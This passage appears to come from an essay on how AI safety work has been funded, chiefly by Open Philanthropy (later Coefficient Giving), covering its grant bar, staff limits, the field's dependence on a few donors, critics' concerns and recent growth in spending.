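Staff time also affected the bar itself. Tier-5 grants, which made up about 30% of past spending, qualified only if they were quick to investigate. An overworked team would have had to turn down more of them, so the staff shortage raised the bar in practice.

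Small projects probably suffered most from this. Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, with an average size of about $1.3 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers, made 135 with an average of $38,000. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave these figures and suggested that a $1 million grant to a well-known organisation may take about as much work as a $10,000 grant to an individual. If so, a funder with plenty of money and few staff will tend to choose the organisation.

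The smaller funders, by contrast, seemed to be running short of money. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, reported in July 2023 that grantmakers had told him for years they had more money than good projects, but that this had reversed within the past month or two. He was not a grantmaker and was mostly passing on what he had heard in conversation, but several people in the field replied that it matched their experience. Another commenter estimated that total AI safety funding had been flat for about two years while the number of researchers grew by around 30% a year. If so, funding per researcher had fallen by about 40%.

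The number of applications is weaker evidence, because people can request money for bad projects as well as good ones. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme partly funded by Jaan Tallinn, had $5 million to give away. About 600 applicants requested some $150 million, so it could fund only about 3% of the total amount requested. Using a rough model, one commenter estimated that the high-quality requests came to $2–3 million, which Lightspeed could have funded in full. But the estimate ranged from $25,000 to $25 million, so it does not rule out a serious shortage.

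The Long-Term Future Fund's figures are more informative because its managers had a target of about $1 million a month, which they thought they could spend usefully. *EA Funds organisational update* predicted that donors would give only about $120,000 a month by default, which Open Philanthropy would triple to $360,000 by adding $2 for every $1. In August 2023, Linch and calebp appealed for more in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. By 13 September the fund had raised $1.1 million, or $3.3 million after matching. Spread over six months, that is $550,000 a month, $450,000 short of the target.

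This gap was therefore left after a fairly successful appeal. Linch, one of the fund's managers, wrote at the time that the fund was no longer "very funding constrained", although it could still make good grants with more money. Part of the shortage arose because Open Philanthropy had switched from funding the fund directly to matching other people's donations, so that the two could become more independent.

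So an independent researcher could find money very scarce in 2023 while Open Philanthropy's staff had more money than they had time to give away. One commenter on Wentworth's post disagreed, arguing that a funder raises its bar when money is the limit. Money was the limit when Open Philanthropy chose its bar, but by autumn 2023 its staff already had more plausible AI proposals than they could assess, and a lower bar would mostly have lengthened the queue. It would have sped up spending only if staff had also investigated grants less thoroughly, as the Future Fund's staff had done.

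### Berger's verdict in 2025

In March 2025 Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had been too slow to expand its spending on technical AI safety and was "now playing catchup". One of the two main reasons he gave was the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people. Peter Favaloro took over the technical programme from Cotra in late 2024 after Open Philanthropy searched for a senior outside expert and failed to find one. Berger also thought Open Philanthropy had been too slow to hire people for AI information security, such as preventing the theft of AI models, even though staff had recognised its importance early on.

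The other reason was disappointment with what earlier technical grants had achieved. Berger thought he and his colleagues had not revised their views fast enough as AI improved. More capable models had made technical research more promising, because researchers could now test some long-predicted dangers on real systems and try countermeasures.

Berger's second reason is partly about how staff applied the bar, though he did not blame the bar itself. A grantmaker who expects little from a type of research will judge more of it to fall below any given bar. If Berger is right, staff underestimated what technical grants could achieve, and a lower bar would have let through some of the projects they undervalued. But it would also have let through weaker projects in every other programme, so improving the estimates would have been a better fix.

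### Why spending rose

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. One grant of $160 million, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was almost as large as the 2024 total. Staff had also become much quicker at approving grants. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, they approved an initial $10 million for him to set up an institute. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator.

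Coefficient Giving explains the urgency by saying that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that a wave of new donors may be coming. It mentions the bar only once in its announcement, when it describes removing steps that had delayed grants "clearly above our bar". It does not explain where the bar is or whether it has moved, so the growth is not direct evidence that the 2023 bar was too high. The faster procedures and larger grants fit better with the view that limited staff time had held back spending, and Coefficient Giving still calls staff time its main constraint.

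The growth also partly supports Karnofsky's decision to save. He had wanted to keep capital for the period just before transformative AI, and the money was available when staff began to think this period might be close. But staff would probably have found it easier to spend the money well if more research groups had been able to grow in 2023 and 2024.

In 2026 the bar still excluded some work. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, who sometimes helps the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants, named five organisations that could make good use of another $10 million, and asked how they could still need money if the only shortage was of grantmakers. A Coefficient Giving staff member replied that some organisations were looking for other funders, some had only recently become able to use more money, and some were waiting for an investigation that nobody had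 time to do. Others could do some good with more money, but not enough per dollar to meet the bar.

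## Dependence on one funder

If Open Philanthropy turns an organisation down, the organisation's chances of finding money elsewhere depend on how much other donors give. McAleese estimates in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* that Open Philanthropy accounted for about 57% of spending by the three main AI safety funds in 2023. The other two were the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the much smaller Long-Term Future Fund.

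AI companies also pay for safety research. McAleese values the work of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture at about $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million, by multiplying rough guesses of each team's size by the cost of employing its members. Adding this to the three funds' spending lowers Open Philanthropy's share from 57% to 41%, or to between 34% and 46% across the range. But the companies spend this money on their own staff, so 57% is the more useful figure for a nonprofit or an independent researcher looking for a grant.

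| AI safety spending | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | over $70M | $46M | $63.6M |
| Future Fund | $32M | – | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7M | $30M | $13.2M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $5M | $4.3M | $4M |
| Open Philanthropy's share | about 61% | 57% | 79% |

(The 2022 figures for Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund come from a commenter on Wentworth's post. An earlier version of McAleese's overview has the Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure for that year, and the overview's LessWrong page has the estimates for 2024.)

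Without the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy's share in 2022 would have been about 85%. The share did not jump in 2023, after the Future Fund closed, because Open Philanthropy spent less that year and the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent about four times as much on AI safety as in 2022. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund cut back in 2024, Open Philanthropy's share rose to 79%. In 2023, about 95% of the three funds' spending came through grantmakers that relied on either Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, or Moskovitz and Tuna.

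The 2024 share may be too low, because Coefficient Giving's own, broader total for that year is $168 million. A more recent comparison, *AI safety funder bulletin*, still calls Coefficient Giving the biggest funder by far. The bulletin lists $6 million for Manifund, a crowdfunding and regranting platform, and $3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund, while Coefficient Giving expects to spend over $1 billion in 2026.

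Some of the money that other grantmakers give away comes from Open Philanthropy. It supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022 and $3.1 million in 2023, when the fund made $6.7 million in grants. Counting the AI spending that this money paid for as Open Philanthropy's own would raise its 2023 share from 57% to about 60%. Open Philanthropy also paid the whole operating budget of EA Funds, which houses the fund, and employed the fund's chair, so an applicant it had rejected could end up asking one of its own staff for money.

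Grantees cannot all become less dependent on Open Philanthropy by drawing on the field's existing donors. If Open Philanthropy supplies 60% of a field's $100 million, the average group, weighted by budget, gets 60% of its money from Open Philanthropy. Suppose that small groups with combined budgets of $20 million reduce their reliance to 10%. The remaining groups, with $80 million, must then get $58 million from Open Philanthropy, or 72.5% of their budgets. The average falls only if new donors arrive or Open Philanthropy gives less.

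### What worried the critics

In January 2023 about ten members of the effective altruism movement anonymously published a critique, *Doing EA Better*. They wrote that Open Philanthropy, and FTX before it failed, had an "almost hegemonic" role in funding many areas of work on threats to humanity's survival.

Their simplest worry was that many projects depended on a few people's fortunes in technology and cryptocurrency, two closely connected industries, so one slump could hurt all of them. This is roughly what happened in 2022, when Open Philanthropy's assets fell in the same year that FTX collapsed. Smaller donors did not offset these losses, since their money often came from the same industries. *EA Funds organisational update* lists crypto and technology stocks among the causes of a fall in donations to EA Funds. By March 2024 Open Philanthropy's assets had recovered about half their losses,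 and Berger wrote that Moskovitz was gradually moving his money out of Meta.

A dominant funder's mistakes also do more damage, because a project it undervalues may have no other source of funding. Claire Zabel, who ran Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-growth programme, wanted to support other grantmakers partly to guard against her own organisation's "potential blindspots". But a separate fund's judgement is not always independent. According to the organisational update, some managers at EA Funds thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than even the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who evaluated them thought necessary. Berger later admitted that staff had been slow to see the promise of technical research, the kind of error that more independent funders might have made up for.

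*Doing EA Better* also argues that people keep quiet about their funders. Its main example is *Democratising Risk*, a paper by Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp that criticised some of the movement's approaches to existential risk. Senior figures tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders, and Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors because of it. Another writer had warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried, in an entry to a contest for criticisms of the movement. The writer used a pseudonym to avoid harming their career, and the entry did not win a prize.

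Karnofsky replied that Open Philanthropy tried to judge applicants by what they had achieved and what they proposed, without penalising them for their opinions. He thought weak results or a poor fit with its goals were much more likely reasons for rejection. But he sympathised with people whose work suited only one funder, and accepted that their position could feel fragile.

It is hard to tell how common such fear was. *Criticism Thread*, a forum post inviting complaints about Open Philanthropy, notes how few specific ones had appeared there, which could reflect either fear or satisfaction. Someone who had worked as a funder pointed out that even anonymous surveys miss a lot, because a detailed complaint usually reveals which grantee made it. Habryka criticised Open Philanthropy at length under his own name, but he was unusually well placed to do so because Lightcone could turn to Tallinn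 and other donors.

### Influence in Washington

People outside the movement worried that one funder was paying for too much of the expert advice on AI that reached American politicians. Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It did this through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped start. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given the think tank RAND more than $15 million that year and supplied almost all the funding for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

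Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared this would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Some experts with Open Philanthropy funding supported licences for advanced AI, which she thought would protect leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests.

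Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, denied that money was the motive. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies, not smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Fortune (2023) noted that a 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, but described the arrangement as a reminder of how exposed the government is to special interests.

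Berger replied in March 2024 that it was good for people to ask hard questions and that he wanted more funders to get involved. He added that Open Philanthropy's grantees disagreed profoundly about catastrophic risks. For example, some had found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, while RAND had found no added risk from current models. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Open Philanthropy pays for particular conclusions. It is a weaker answer to Raji, who was worried about which subjects get studied at all, because both findings were about catastrophic risk. Levine's point that many of Open Philanthropy's policy grantees did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe is a better answer to her, though he gave no figures.

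### The donors narrow their giving

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller areas and, by default, would not expand into new causes in the near term. The cuts came to less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. At Open Philanthropy's 2023 rate of spending, a 10% cut to AI safety would have been a little under $5 million, which is small for Good Ventures but about as much as the Long-Term Future Fund spent on AI safety that year.

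Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas. Berger gave one example, research on whether digital minds (minds that run on computers) could matter morally, which Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to explore. Habryka said Lightcone could also no longer get Open Philanthropy grants, despite its work for AI safety researchers. He thought Good Ventures was blacklisting certain methods, associations and conclusions more than it was choosing priorities, and he expected this to discourage people from following arguments to unpopular conclusions.

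The announcement said that fast expansion had overstretched Good Ventures, because each new area took up its leaders' time and energy. Moskovitz added that he had less attention, energy and political influence to spare than money. He had chosen to drop areas where he lacked conviction and expected the most trouble. Many readers thought he meant bad publicity, but he considered that reading too narrow. He said he felt responsible for what his money supported, and he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to defer to it on everything.

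Someone suggested that Good Ventures could give an independent grantmaker a large endowment and let it choose the grants. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but Open Philanthropy's staff persuaded him that the public would still hold him responsible. People in San Francisco had already blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney he had not voted for. His only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported the district attorney.

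Berger apologised to the grantees who lost funding. He stressed that Good Ventures still expected to increase its giving through Open Philanthropy, but he called relying so heavily on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on catastrophic risks. Staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that took up much of the donors' attention. This requirement differed from the bar Karnofsky had set in January 2023, because a project could offer excellent value for money and still demand too much of the donors' attention.

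In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to fund work on digital minds and agreed to consider, case by case, more proposals in right-of-centre AI policy and in research on humanity's long-term prospects. The critics were therefore right that a donor's preferences can cut off funding for an area for reasons unrelated to its value, though this affected only a small part of the portfolio and the donors partly reversed it. A small group in one of those areas could still have closed during the 15 months without its most likely funder.

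### Would more donors have helped?

FTX had seemed to be solving this problem. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* puts the wealth committed to effective altruism at close to $50 billion at its peak, when Forbes valued Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion. The movement appeared to have two backers of similar wealth, and Moskovitz said that FTX's arrival had felt like the beginning of real plurality. But the Future Fund also depended on a single donor, and it proved far less reliable than Open Philanthropy.

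A second donor makes a field safer only if the two are unlikely to fail together. Suppose a field gets $100 million a year from one donor who has a 10% chance of failing. If two independent donors give $50 million each, with the same chance of failure, the field has a 1% chance of losing everything and an 18% chance of losing half. The average loss is still $10 million, but the field suffers smaller setbacks more often, and more of its groups are likely to survive. Much of this benefit disappears if both donors' fortunes depend on the same market.

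A large donor is also hard to blame for the absence of others. *A libertarian socialist's view on how EA can improve* points out that nobody was turning rich donors away to protect Moskovitz's influence. The post suggests that the movement should encourage more people to start companies and give away the proceeds. Open Philanthropy simply giving less would not help. Halving its AI safety spending in 2023 would have reduced its share of funding from 57% to 40% and left the field with $23 million less.

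Habryka disagreed that Open Philanthropy was blameless. He had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, which he wanted to develop into a service for new donors. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to fund this work and had repeatedly discouraged it. One commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to pay, since a programme that ran on Open Philanthropy's money would hardly be independent of it. Habryka answered that he had asked only for development and running costs. His criticism seems at least partly fair, since Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility.

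*Doing EA Better* proposed sharing out the decisions instead. The movement would try letting experts and randomly chosen members decide how to spend small pots of money, and expand whatever worked. Karnofsky saw no good way to define who counted as a member, and had not seen an alternative that looked very promising. Sharing decisions might have reduced the blind spots, but the same couple would still have supplied the money.

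### New grantmakers and old money

Skoglund and Jona counted five new grantmakers in 2023: Lightspeed Grants, Manifund's regranting programme, the Foresight Institute's AI safety fund, the Nonlinear Network and Meta Charity Funders. Four of them planned to give a total of $8.5–9.7 million that year to AI safety and other causes, far less than the Future Fund had awarded for AI safety alone. Tallinn, an existing funder, provided part of Lightspeed's money. Habryka later stopped most of his work on Lightspeed, in part because Open Philanthropy had cut its support for Lightcone's other programmes.

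Tallinn could not have replaced Open Philanthropy alone. McAleese puts his fortune at about $900 million and Moskovitz's at more than $12 billion.

Open Philanthropy and EA Funds began to separate in August 2023. The chairs of the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister fund for community infrastructure, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, agreed to step down. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with matching money, up to $3.5 million for each fund. It did not match donations from the biggest existing donors, because Zabel thought including them could make the funds more dependent on the same few people. EA Funds staff hoped the separation would also make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy.

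Open Philanthropy supplied two-thirds of every matched donation, compared with about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022, so the match did not reduce its share of the money. But other donors now decided how much it gave. Open Philanthropy was still helping to pay EA Funds' running costs when EA Funds announced its merger with the Centre for Effective Altruism in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*. Open Philanthropy's *EA Funds operating expenses 2025* records two grants totalling $602,000, mostly for the salaries of staff who handle operations and the practical side of grants.

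After the June 2024 announcement, Open Philanthropy put more effort into finding and advising other donors, which Berger described in 2025 as part of a major change of direction. Its November 2025 newsletter featured an article in which he and Liz Givens, the director of partnerships, argued that AI safety and security needed more philanthropy. Outside donors reportedly supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy directed in 2024, and more than $200 million in 2025. Those figures cover all its causes, so they don't show how much went to AI safety.

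Outside money that goes through Open Philanthropy protects grantees if Moskovitz and Tuna lose money or interest. It does less to correct blind spots or reduce the fear of speaking out, because the same staff still assess the applications. Habryka therefore thought that a very large new donor should set up a separate organisation, perhaps by hiring some of Open Philanthropy's staff. Moskovitz hoped instead that more donors would make Open Philanthropy less dependent on him, and said he would be happy to leave its board.

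### Donors from AI companies

Many of the next large donors may be people who work for AI companies. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a December 2025 post by the writer jenn, discusses their expected donations and calls for a more open debate about who decides how to spend such money. There seems to be no public total yet for what they, or the other new philanthropists Coefficient Giving wrote about in 2026, have given to AI safety.

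Employees of AI companies often hold much of their wealth in their employers' shares, so a crash in the industry could make many of them poorer at once. It would also hurt some older donors, including Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz, who took part in it. Relying on donors whose wealth depends on AI companies has one advantage for AI safety, since they will be richest when those companies are booming, which may also be when the work is most urgent. But it makes the conflict of interest that Stretton described more direct, because some of the research and regulation these donors might fund could lower the value of their shares.
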